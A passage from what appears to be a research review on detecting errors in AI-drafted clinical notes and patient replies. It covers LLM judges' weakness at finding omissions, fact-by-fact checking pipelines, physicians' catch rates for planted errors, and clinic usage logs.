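The experiment can't show whether rejecting revisions helped, because the researchers did not test the full pipeline without that step. The same model wrote both versions and chose between them, so whatever led it to write a bad revision may also have led it to keep that revision. The pipeline also took about three times as long as generating a single answer.

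### Checking a draft against a list

A loop that checks only the claims in a draft can't find omissions, but one that uses a checklist can at least find missing items that are on the list. In a simulation with the records of 50 hospital patients, GPT-4o-mini drafted discharge plans, and a rule-based program checked whether each plan covered follow-up appointments, medicines, patient education and symptom monitoring. The share of plans that covered all four was 32% without self-correction and 86% with it.

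Without self-correction, the model's stated confidence was high for nearly all of its incomplete plans, so it did not help identify what was missing.

This gain comes from an outside requirement, the list of four items that the system was given for every plan. But the same items were also used to measure success, and the program checked only that each was present. A plan with an instruction to restart a discontinued drug would have passed, because it mentioned medicines.

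## Experiments on models that check for false and missing statements

An LLM judge reports errors without rewriting the draft, so it can't make a correct statement wrong, as a self-correction loop can. But recent experiments suggest that LLM judges find false statements far more reliably than omissions.

### Checking statements that are on the page

VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues described in 2026, checks the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. Its best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements, as Fox and colleagues report in their audit of three scribes.

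A checker can often agree with clinicians and still miss most false statements. If 90% of the statements were true, a program that accepted everything would agree with the clinicians 90% of the time without finding any errors. Some of the disagreements may also be about statements that clinicians would disagree on among themselves.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to write discharge summaries but checked them with fixed rules rather than another LLM. Their program splits both the summary and the patient's record into small propositions, each with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. It then compares numbers and dates, looks for contradictions such as a missing "not", and checks whether each item in the summary appears in the record.

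The same input always produces the same verdict, and a hospital can trace which rule led to it. But Zeba and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover rare and specialised conditions poorly, and that the verdicts depend on how well the program extracts the propositions. The program also checks only the claims in the summary, so it doesn't detect omissions. A developer could make it check whether facts in the record appear in the summary, but would then have to decide which of the record's many facts belong there.

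Judges can find some false statements even without a record. MEDEC, a benchmark that Ben Abacha and colleagues published in 2025, consists of clinical texts that are either correct or contain one error that physicians have labelled. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues gave 300 of these texts to a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which could use only the text and its own medical knowledge. The judge flagged 51.3% of the 156 texts with errors at a threshold that flagged 10% of the 144 correct ones. Every error in MEDEC replaces a correct statement with a wrong one, so the benchmark can't test for omissions.

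### Pairs of notes that differ by one error

For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes to compare the two kinds of error. The notes in each pair are the same except that one has a single planted error. They excluded five pairs because they had used the same consultations to develop prompts. Of the remaining 495 pairs, 293 have an omission and 202 have an added or altered statement.

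A model compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one important discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. To produce correct versions, the team therefore had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the note to match before introducing an error.

Removing a fact was harder than expected because 32% of the facts the team looked for in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact, 55 failed the team's checks, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The final set includes 150 omissions with no trace of the fact, 86 with a fragment left, and 57 with a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

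The main measure is paired discrimination. The judge scores each note separately, and a pair counts as 1 if the flawed note gets the lower score, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is 0.5 for a judge that can't tell the notes apart. One judge gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of the omission pairs and an equal score in 63%, so its result was

0.27 + 0.63 / 2 ≈ 0.585.

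The researchers tested eight judges, all based on GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning. Each judge checked for either false statements alone or both false and missing ones. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it did this either once or eight times. The table shows four of the eight designs.

| Judge | Paired: added or altered text | Paired: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
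|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| False and missing, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| False and missing, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| False and missing, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered text and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

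Even 0.63 overstates how useful the judge would be in a clinic, where there is no correct version of the note for comparison. The judge has to flag or pass each note on its own, and its flags help only if it flags flawed notes much more often than correct ones. The judge that flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions also flagged nearly a third of the correct notes. For the judge with the best paired result, the difference between flag rates of 8.3% and 6.5% could be due to chance.

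The gap also appeared with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini judge that gave a single score for both kinds of error reached 0.961 on added or altered text and 0.683 on omissions. It was more useful on single notes than the GPT-5.4 version, flagging 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of correct notes.

The team built all the pairs with added or altered text earlier than most of the omission pairs, and with a different procedure. This probably doesn't explain the gap, which was slightly wider when the team counted only the newest omission pairs.

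### Why omissions are harder to detect

Fox and colleagues propose that an omission leaves the judge no text to examine. When the note about the man with the cough includes "losartan 100 mg", the judge can look up losartan in the transcript. But if the note leaves out his penicillin rash, nothing in the note points to that passage, so the judge has to find the rash in the full conversation, identify it as important and check that the note doesn't mention it.

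The idea comes partly from AbsenceBench, a non-medical test by Fu and colleagues (2025). Models received a document and an edited copy, and they were much better at finding insertions than deletions. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to one another, because a gap contains nothing to relate. Models did better when placeholders marked the missing text. Placeholders can't help with a clinical note, because inserting one requires already knowing where the omission is.

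If this explanation is right, rewording the question should make little difference. The team tested this with a judge from its own company's product. The judge's prompt states that omissions are not errors. When the team deleted that exclusion, the share of flawed notes flagged fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. When the team told the judge to report important omissions, the share rose to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of the correct notes.

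Asking about omissions can also make a judge flag more texts without making it better at telling wrong texts from correct ones. On the MEDEC texts, which have no omissions, adding a question about completeness raised the share of errors flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of correct texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the threshold was set to flag 10% of the correct texts, the judge found the same share of errors with both prompts.

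Changing the task helped more. The researchers compared several versions on 131 omission pairs that they had kept out of prompt development:

| What the model received or had to do | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Score the whole note | 0.570 |
| Score the whole note, with a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 |
| Score the whole note, with more room to reason | 0.670 |
| Score the whole note, with both the list and more room to reason | 0.699 |
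| Give a separate verdict on each listed fact | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and most of the rest seems to come from requiring the judge to give an answer for every fact. The one-third estimate is rough because the result with the list comes from a single run, and the judge's score without the list varied from 0.508 to 0.603 between runs.

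### Checking one fact at a time

The team developed two methods that list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Suppose the draft about the man with the cough is correct except that it never mentions penicillin.

The first method is a pipeline of several models:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 for a typical consultation. The list includes "switched from ramipril to losartan 50 mg" and "penicillin once caused a rash".
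2. GPT-5.5 removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades the importance of the rest. The grading instructions give an omitted drug allergy as an example of a critical error.
3. GPT-5.4 receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It marks the losartan as present and the penicillin rash as absent.
4. GPT-5.5 looks again for the absent facts and can overturn a verdict only by quoting the note. It finds no mention of penicillin.
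5. The pipeline flags the note because a critical fact is absent. The clinician receives the missing fact, its grade and the supporting quotation from the transcript.

The second method uses a single prompt. GPT-5.4 reads the transcript and the note together, with instructions to make a mental inventory of the important facts, check that the note contains them, and then check the note's statements against the transcript. It scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 is a flag. If the model detects the missing rash, the note might get a 9. The model is also instructed to list the problems, but the researchers based the flag only on the score, so a clinician rereading a flagged note doesn't know where to look.

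That inventory step came from GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that perform best. The researchers were using it to improve an ordinary judge. The new prompt did poorly at first, flagging 23.0% of the notes with omissions and 21.9% of the correct ones. It became useful only when the researchers let GPT-5.4 reason at enough length to work through the inventory.

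| Result on the benchmark | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Correct notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Paired discrimination on added or altered text | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Both methods are clearly better than the eight ordinary judges at finding omissions but still miss most of them. The pipeline is also poor at finding false statements, because an invented fact doesn't make any fact on the list disappear. A clinic using it would need a second judge to find false statements.

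The pipeline finds many more omissions when its last step applies the rule about critical facts than when it averages the verdicts into one score. A single missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. In the notes kept out of prompt development, averaging found 7.6% of the omissions and the rule found 20.6%, with the same number of false alarms. The researchers devised the rule after seeing those verdicts, but it also found 27.8% of the omissions in 162 other pairs.

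"Critical" may be too strong a word for some of the flags. A physician on the team graded ten facts that had triggered the rule and at first considered only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical. The other four, which included a patient's age, still seemed worth recording but less urgent.

The benchmark may also favour the pipeline, because the pipeline repeats the steps the researchers used to build the benchmark and uses some of the same models. To test this, they wrote a simpler checker with different prompts and had GPT-5.4 list the facts. This checker scored 0.817 on omissions, so the advantage doesn't depend on one set of prompts. But it flagged almost every correct note, because its list of about 62 facts included many that no real note would contain.

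The same physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which system had produced which verdict. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. In one case, the ordinary judge had passed a note in all three runs even though it omitted a clindamycin allergy, while the pipeline identified the missing allergy. The sample was small, and the physician was an author of the study.

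### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods would pass a draft that leaves the penicillin rash out of the allergy list but mentions it in the history. The pipeline checks whether the note contains the fact, so it would find the rash in the history and mark it as present. With the single prompt, the model would also find the rash when it goes through its inventory, and it is instructed not to penalise a note for recording a fact only once.

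This happened almost every time in the benchmark. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes with a full restatement. The single prompt flagged four of them, compared with 80 of the 150 notes from which the fact had disappeared completely.

Some auditors would not count these as omissions, but a prescriber who looks only at the allergy list will miss the rash. In 55 of the 61 such notes in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the mention the team had removed. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would make the problem one of misplaced text. They have not tested this, and a checker would need to know which facts belong in which section.

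### From planted errors to notes by commercial scribes

Each flawed note in the benchmark has one planted error, and its twin contains every fact on the team's list. Notes from real products are messier, so the researchers also ran both methods and the best ordinary judge on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and no error of any kind in the other 174.

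With the benchmark's thresholds, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the flagged notes without a confirmed omission may have genuine omissions that the audit's strict standard excluded. Even so, a clinic could not adopt the benchmark's thresholds and expect the same results as on the benchmark.

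After the team chose a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. The best ordinary judge flagged 29.9% and 9.8% at its original threshold. The judge therefore did much better on these notes than on the benchmark, where it could barely separate flawed notes from correct ones, possibly because a scribe's note with an omission often has other errors too, and the judge may have flagged those. The benchmark shows how hard omissions are to detect on their own, but it may exaggerate how often an ordinary judge would pass a bad note.

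The pipeline's explanations were more reliable than its thresholds. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45 it named the same missing fact as the audit. The team matched the facts by their wording, so the count of 34 is approximate.

No independent clinician has confirmed that the facts removed for the benchmark had to be in the notes. The list of required facts is also longer than many clinicians would use, so some omissions might be acceptable in practice. As in their audit, the authors have a commercial interest, because they work at Composo and designed the pipeline. They have published the benchmark, prompts and verdicts, so other researchers can repeat the tests with newer models.

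### What such a judge would do in a loop

A self-correction loop that used an ordinary judge as its verifier could remove false statements while leaving omissions in place or adding to them. Suppose a note should contain 25 facts but gets two wrong and leaves out three. The judge rejects the two wrong statements. Three facts are still missing if the model corrects those statements, and five are missing if it deletes them. Either way, the judge then accepts every statement in the note, and the loop ends.

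Fox and colleagues did not run their judges in a loop, so they can't show how often this would happen. But in the guideline experiment by Masimov and colleagues, the model sometimes weakened a claim instead of correcting it.

A rewriting loop could use the pipeline's output to restore missing facts, because each flag includes what is missing and a quote from the transcript. It would fix only the omissions the pipeline finds, and false alarms would add unnecessary text. The loop would also need a separate check for false statements, and both checks would have to run again after every rewrite in case the model deleted or invented something.

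With an ordinary judge as the verifier, omissions would probably make up a larger share of the errors that reach the clinician, and the judge's approval would be weak evidence that nothing is missing. The clinician may partly compensate for this weakness, since physicians in an experiment described in the next section caught omissions about as often as false statements.

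## Experiments in which clinicians review drafts with known errors

Researchers can measure how many errors clinicians catch by giving them drafts with known errors. The most direct experiment used draft replies to patients. Biro and colleagues, who also audited two ambient scribes, published it in April 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*.

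### Twenty doctors and four flawed replies

The team recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, each doctor read 18 messages of the kind patients send through a portal, along with an AI-drafted reply to each. The doctors edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the replies contained a serious error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes all four:

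- One reply had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses, although the child in question had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The clinical reference service Epocrates reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it adequately. The catch rate was therefore 25% to 35%. Only five doctors flagged the missed ketoacidosis. Nineteen of the 20 sent at least one of the four replies with an error still in it.

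Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed reply without any edits, so another four to eight must have edited the reply but left the error in or corrected it inadequately. An edit log would count those replies as edited, although they were still unsafe.

In a survey after the task, 15 of the 20 doctors agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 18 agreed that they were trustworthy. At least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one with a serious error. They had some reason for this opinion, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no known error and "safe to use" could mean safe with a doctor's review. But a hospital that surveyed its doctors this way would have learned little about how many errors they were missing.

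### How precise the catch rate is

Twenty doctors are a small sample. If six of them catch an error, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. That result rules out a catch rate near 90% for these errors, but the true rate could be 20% or 50%.

Across the four errors, PcMED Project reports that the doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the flawed drafts, so they adequately corrected about 26 or 27 of the 80 they reviewed. If all 80 reviews were independent, the confidence interval for the correction rate would run from about 23% to 45%. That range is too narrow, because the reviews came from only 20 doctors and concerned only four errors. A different set of four could be much easier or harder to catch, and recruiting more doctors would not remove that uncertainty.

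Nor does the single perfect score prove that one doctor was an unusually good reviewer. If every doctor had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, the chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four is

1 − (1 − (1/3)^4)^20 ≈ 0.22,

or about 22%.

A catch rate of one in three falls between the 20% and 40% used in the earlier worked example of stacked checks, but none of these drafts had been through a self-correction loop.

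### Why the doctors may have missed the errors

The researchers considered several explanations, according to Medical Economics. The doctors may have trusted the software too much or read the draft as agreeing with what they already thought. A plausible answer may also have kept them from considering another diagnosis, and heavy workloads may have made them less careful. Biro and colleagues add that the doctors may have been less vigilant because most drafts were sound.

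The last explanation, fading attention, is the least convincing for this experiment because more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed. The laboratory studies of rare targets described earlier found the largest losses in detection when only about 1% of items contained a target. To test for fading attention, the researchers would need to vary the share of flawed drafts or compare how often clinicians caught errors near the start and near the end of the session.

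Automation bias is more plausible but also unproven. A doctor who did not know the current vaccination advice would also have missed that error in a nurse's reply. The experiment lacked a comparison group, either of doctors who reviewed the same replies under a human author's name or of doctors who answered the messages from scratch, so nobody can tell how many of the misses were due to the AI draft and how many to gaps in the doctors' knowledge.

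### Omissions and false statements

Fox and colleagues contrast this experiment with their LLM judges, which found false statements far more easily than omissions. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each type of error. They conclude that human reviewers miss omissions too, "but not selectively", though they call the comparison only indicative because the tasks and texts were so different.

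Even that may be too strong, because there were only four errors in total, and so only a few of each kind. If five doctors catch an omission and seven catch a false statement, chance could easily explain the difference.

The omissions in the replies also differed from those in consultation notes. The ketoacidosis reply lacked a warning, but the message the doctor was answering contained the signs of the illness, and she had to recognise what they meant. To notice that a consultation note leaves out a penicillin rash, a doctor needs to remember the rash, not make a diagnosis. *For the record* concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard to identify. The similar catch rates for replies are therefore weak evidence about notes.

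### Edited replies that stay close to the draft

A draft can also influence a doctor who corrects its obvious faults. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, compared replies doctors wrote themselves with replies they made by editing an AI draft. The study took place in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 generated 100 questions from hypothetical cancer patients, and an oncologist edited them for realism.

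Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions as they would at work. They then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them acceptable to send. Each doctor handled 26 questions in both stages, for a total of 156 assessments. Some questions went to two doctors.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the edited replies. Two other physicians helped sort the content into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in for an examination. By this measure, the edited replies differed significantly from those the doctors had written unaided but not from the drafts. Agreement between doctors on the content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

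Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of automation bias and anchoring (the pull of a starting point on a later judgement). They suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. But the doctors' task was to make each draft acceptable, so an unbiased editor would also have kept most of a good one. The doctors did not know the source of the messages. If they did not know the source of the drafts either, the results are better evidence of anchoring on any available text than of trust in a machine.

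More agreement could be an improvement, because patients with the same question would get more consistent answers. But the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to state what the doctor would do next. The danger is that a doctor who works from such a draft may leave out an instruction she would have given unprompted.

The oncologists judged that GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%) and of death in one. Most of these drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. The two missed emergencies in Biro and colleagues' experiment therefore resemble mistakes that GPT-4 made without anyone planting them. Chen and colleagues had no independent list of errors, so their study can't provide a catch rate.

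In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the study met three of five quality criteria. Their review of 23 studies also includes a more favourable result. In a test with 13 retina specialists, replies that experts wrote from a GPT-4 draft scored best overall for quality, and the experts reported that these replies took less time than writing from scratch. Starting from a good draft can thus improve the reply.

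### Doctors who received wrong diagnostic advice

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The trial used deliberate errors and a control group, but the physicians received diagnostic advice instead of drafts to review. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual resources.

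The 22 physicians in the control group saw recommendations that had no errors. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participant's reasoning, list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
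|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other half, the unadjusted difference of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses would be about 29 points on the flawed cases, and the physicians would still have got about 62% of those cases right.

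NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. Some correct diagnoses may therefore have come from physicians who never read the wrong advice, so the 62% is not a catch rate. The estimate also depends on the two halves being equally difficult.

The preprint attributes the lower scores to automation bias. However, the trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how much of the gap came from wrong advice misleading physicians and how much came from correct advice helping the control group. Wrong advice did no harm on average if physicians working alone would have got about 62% of the flawed cases right, but it accounts for the whole gap if they would have got about 90% right.

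Other research suggests that wrong AI advice can make health professionals less accurate than they would be without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below the participants' baseline. Correct recommendations made accurate decisions much more likely.

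The largest effects come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more advanced training gave strong protection.

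### How taking advice differs from proofreading a note

A doctor who receives diagnostic advice has to decide what is medically true. She can work through the case herself and compare her conclusion with the recommendation. When she reviews a consultation note, she has to decide whether it matches what happened in the consultation. She can't use medical reasoning to work out whether a patient said "six days" or "six weeks", because both are possible.

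Wrong advice also differs from an error in a note because it concerns the main question the clinician is considering, whereas a wrong dose in a note may be one number on a page of correct statements. Clinicians in the trial in Pakistan could ignore the advice and still finish the task. An ambient scribe's draft is the document the clinician has to sign, so she can't set it aside without writing the note herself.

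Experience may also help less with notes than with images. A senior radiologist can recognise that an image doesn't fit the suggested category, but a clinician can't tell from training that a patient never mentioned smoking. The clinician's advantage in reviewing a note is that she was usually present at the visit.

Reviewing replies to patients involved both diagnosis, to detect the missed ketoacidosis, and proofreading, to notice the typo in a medicine's name. Discharge summaries are slow to check against the chart, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently.

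### Scribe notes and hospital summaries

The use of ambient scribes depends on clinicians catching errors in the notes, but researchers have apparently not measured what share they catch. There seems to be no published experiment in which clinicians review and sign scribe notes with planted errors, nor any that measures the catch rate for planted errors in AI-written discharge summaries or chart summaries.

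The closest experiment on AI scribes is *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. Researchers put 20 deliberate interpreter errors into five scripted consultations in Spanish and English and checked whether two products copied them into the notes. Two investigators read the notes to count the errors, but no clinician had to find them during an ordinary review, so the experiment tested only the software.

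Physicians have also searched for single errors in the clinical texts of *MEDEC*, the benchmark on which Fox and colleagues tested an LLM judge. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that physicians consistently flagged subtle inconsistencies that models often overlooked, such as a treatment that did not fit earlier findings about the patient's circulation. They also rarely picked the wrong sentence, a frequent mistake among the models. But finding errors was these physicians' main task, so the comparison is weak evidence of how carefully a doctor would check her notes at the end of a clinic, when she has other work to finish.

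Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) ran a study closer to ordinary work, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They tested a tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records. Some of the researchers work at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and at least one works at Epic. The team selected 100 hospital stays of four to eight days, each with one summary by a physician and one by the model.

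In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, ten residents edited the AI and physician versions of hospital course summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. Eight hospital specialists then compared the results. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the study, report that the residents edited 32% of the characters in the AI versions and 45% in the physicians' versions. Overall quality was similar after editing. The specialists rated the AI versions as more complete but found more confabulations (invented or unsupported statements) in them.

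Small told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, that AI can persuade clinicians that what it shows them is correct. The residents did not know which summaries came from AI, so trust in AI is unlikely to explain the result unless they could guess the author from the style. Polished prose may have made invented statements harder to notice. The residents may also have caught the same share of errors in both versions, leaving more in the AI drafts because those had more to begin with. Comparing the edited texts can't distinguish between these explanations.

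### Human-written drafts as a comparison

Small and colleagues ran the only experiment described here in which clinicians reviewed drafts by other people as well as by AI. They did not plant errors, so they could compare the edited texts but not how often clinicians caught errors.

| Experiment | Material | Planted errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies | In 4 of 18 replies | No control group |
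| Chen and colleagues | AI-drafted replies | None | Replies the same doctors wrote themselves |
| Trial in Pakistan | Diagnostic advice | In 3 of 6 cases, one group only | Error-free AI advice |
| Small and colleagues | Hospital summaries | None | Summaries by physicians |

To isolate automation bias, researchers could give reviewers the same notes with the same planted errors, telling half that a colleague wrote the notes and the other half that an AI did. If both groups caught a third of the errors, the problem would be review in general, and replacing the ambient scribe with a trainee would not solve it.

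Editing can also make a draft worse. JUCM, a journal for urgent care clinicians, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 patient cases with and without AI drafts. The edited drafts scored lower for completeness than the unedited ones (4.23 compared with 4.34 out of 5). The difference was small, but the physicians had apparently cut some useful information. The edited drafts still scored higher for correctness than notes the physicians wrote without AI (4.38 compared with 4.20). A catch rate doesn't include information lost in editing, because it only measures how many of the draft's errors were found.

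The most encouraging figures for human review come from older software, speech recognition. According to *For the record*, review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced this way from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors often make no sense in context, and a doctor who dictated the text knows what she said. An LLM's errors tend to be plausible, so the same reviewers might catch far fewer of them.

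### Whether doctors are more careful in a simulation

Doctors may read less carefully when the patient is fictitious, because overlooking ketoacidosis in an experiment can't harm a child or lead to a lawsuit. Participants also have no history with the patient, whereas a family doctor at work might remember that the child has diabetes. The experiments may therefore underestimate the share of errors that clinicians catch in practice.

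Other features of a simulation may make doctors more careful. Participants know that researchers will examine their work, and after finding one serious error they may look harder for the next. They can also concentrate on the task without patients waiting. These effects run counter to the ones that make doctors less careful, but nobody has measured either kind for AI-written clinical text, so we shouldn't assume that they cancel out.

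People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the share of flawed drafts can also affect the results. Biro and colleagues put serious errors into 22% of their replies. The oncologists in Boston saw a risk of severe harm or death in only 7.7% of their assessments of GPT-4's unaltered drafts. If that is closer to the rate in doctors' inboxes, the experiment may have overestimated how many errors doctors would catch in practice. For notes, 22% is not obviously too high, because the strict audit of three commercial scribes found errors in 31.3%.

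Time limits can distort the result in either direction. Subramanian and Rosner suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar record may have been too short for the residents to detect subtle errors. Yet a limit of three minutes for editing may be realistic, because doctors may not have time for more. In a simulation cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, a doctor with 25 notes a day would spend nearly two hours editing.

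The choice of errors also has a large effect on the average miss rate. A doctor might notice a misspelled medicine and leave it alone because the patient will understand, and a strict scorer would count that as a miss. She would not knowingly let a draft omit a blood clot. A hospital therefore needs to test reviewers on the errors its own software makes.

Mammography researchers have inserted known cases into routine screening to study experts during normal work. The same approach could work for scribe notes. A hospital could insert errors into a small number of drafts, record whether the doctor corrected them, and restore the right text before the note entered the patient's record. It would have to intercept every altered note, because a planted error left in the record could harm the patient.

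## Evidence from clinics: logs, surveys and patient reports

Ordinary clinics lack the full list of errors needed to calculate a catch rate, but their logs show which drafts people used and how much they edited them. Researchers can also ask clinicians and patients what they noticed. This evidence comes from real patients and workloads, which the experiments lacked, but it rarely reveals the errors that everybody missed.

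### Drafts that clinicians did not use

The simplest logs record whether a clinician used a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every patient message. Clinicians could start with the draft, write from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts.

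That figure probably covers only messages that received a reply. Four-fifths of the messages received none, so if the figure covered every draft, nearly all replies would have started from a draft, which would hardly fit the study's description of use as low. If the figure leaves out unanswered messages, only about 4% of all drafts were used to start a reply.

An unused draft doesn't necessarily mean that a clinician caught an error. A nurse may have rejected it because it was wrong, or she may have gone straight to her usual reply screen without reading it. Style also affected which drafts staff used. Physicians favoured shorter drafts and support staff more empathetic ones, and use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its prompts. The log doesn't show whether clinicians corrected the drafts they did use.

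Two other early American pilots had similar limits. HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024) reported that 162 clinicians at Stanford used an average of 20% of the drafts, with no change in the time they spent reading and writing. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* found that physicians at UC San Diego with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. The extra reading time may mean that they checked the drafts carefully, but having a draft to read as well as a message would add time even if they skimmed both.

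*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in other live pilots. Clinicians used few drafts, and those they used almost always needed edits before sending. In the experiment with planted errors, by contrast, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each flawed reply unedited. The difference may be partly because a doctor at work can ignore a poor draft and write her own reply. If so, fewer flawed drafts reach patients than the experiment suggests. The logs can't confirm this because they don't record which drafts were flawed.

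### Comparing drafts with clinicians' own replies

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth College estimated how much of a draft clinicians would have to change. They collected 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies to them. They set aside about 144,000 pairs to train models and tested AI drafts on three smaller sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. For two of the sets, paid clinicians wrote new replies. The third used replies that clinicians had sent through the portal.

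An LLM estimated the edits a clinician would have to make to each draft, but no clinician edited the drafts. The LLM searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. A sentence without a match counted as an addition, and leftover text in the draft counted as a deletion.

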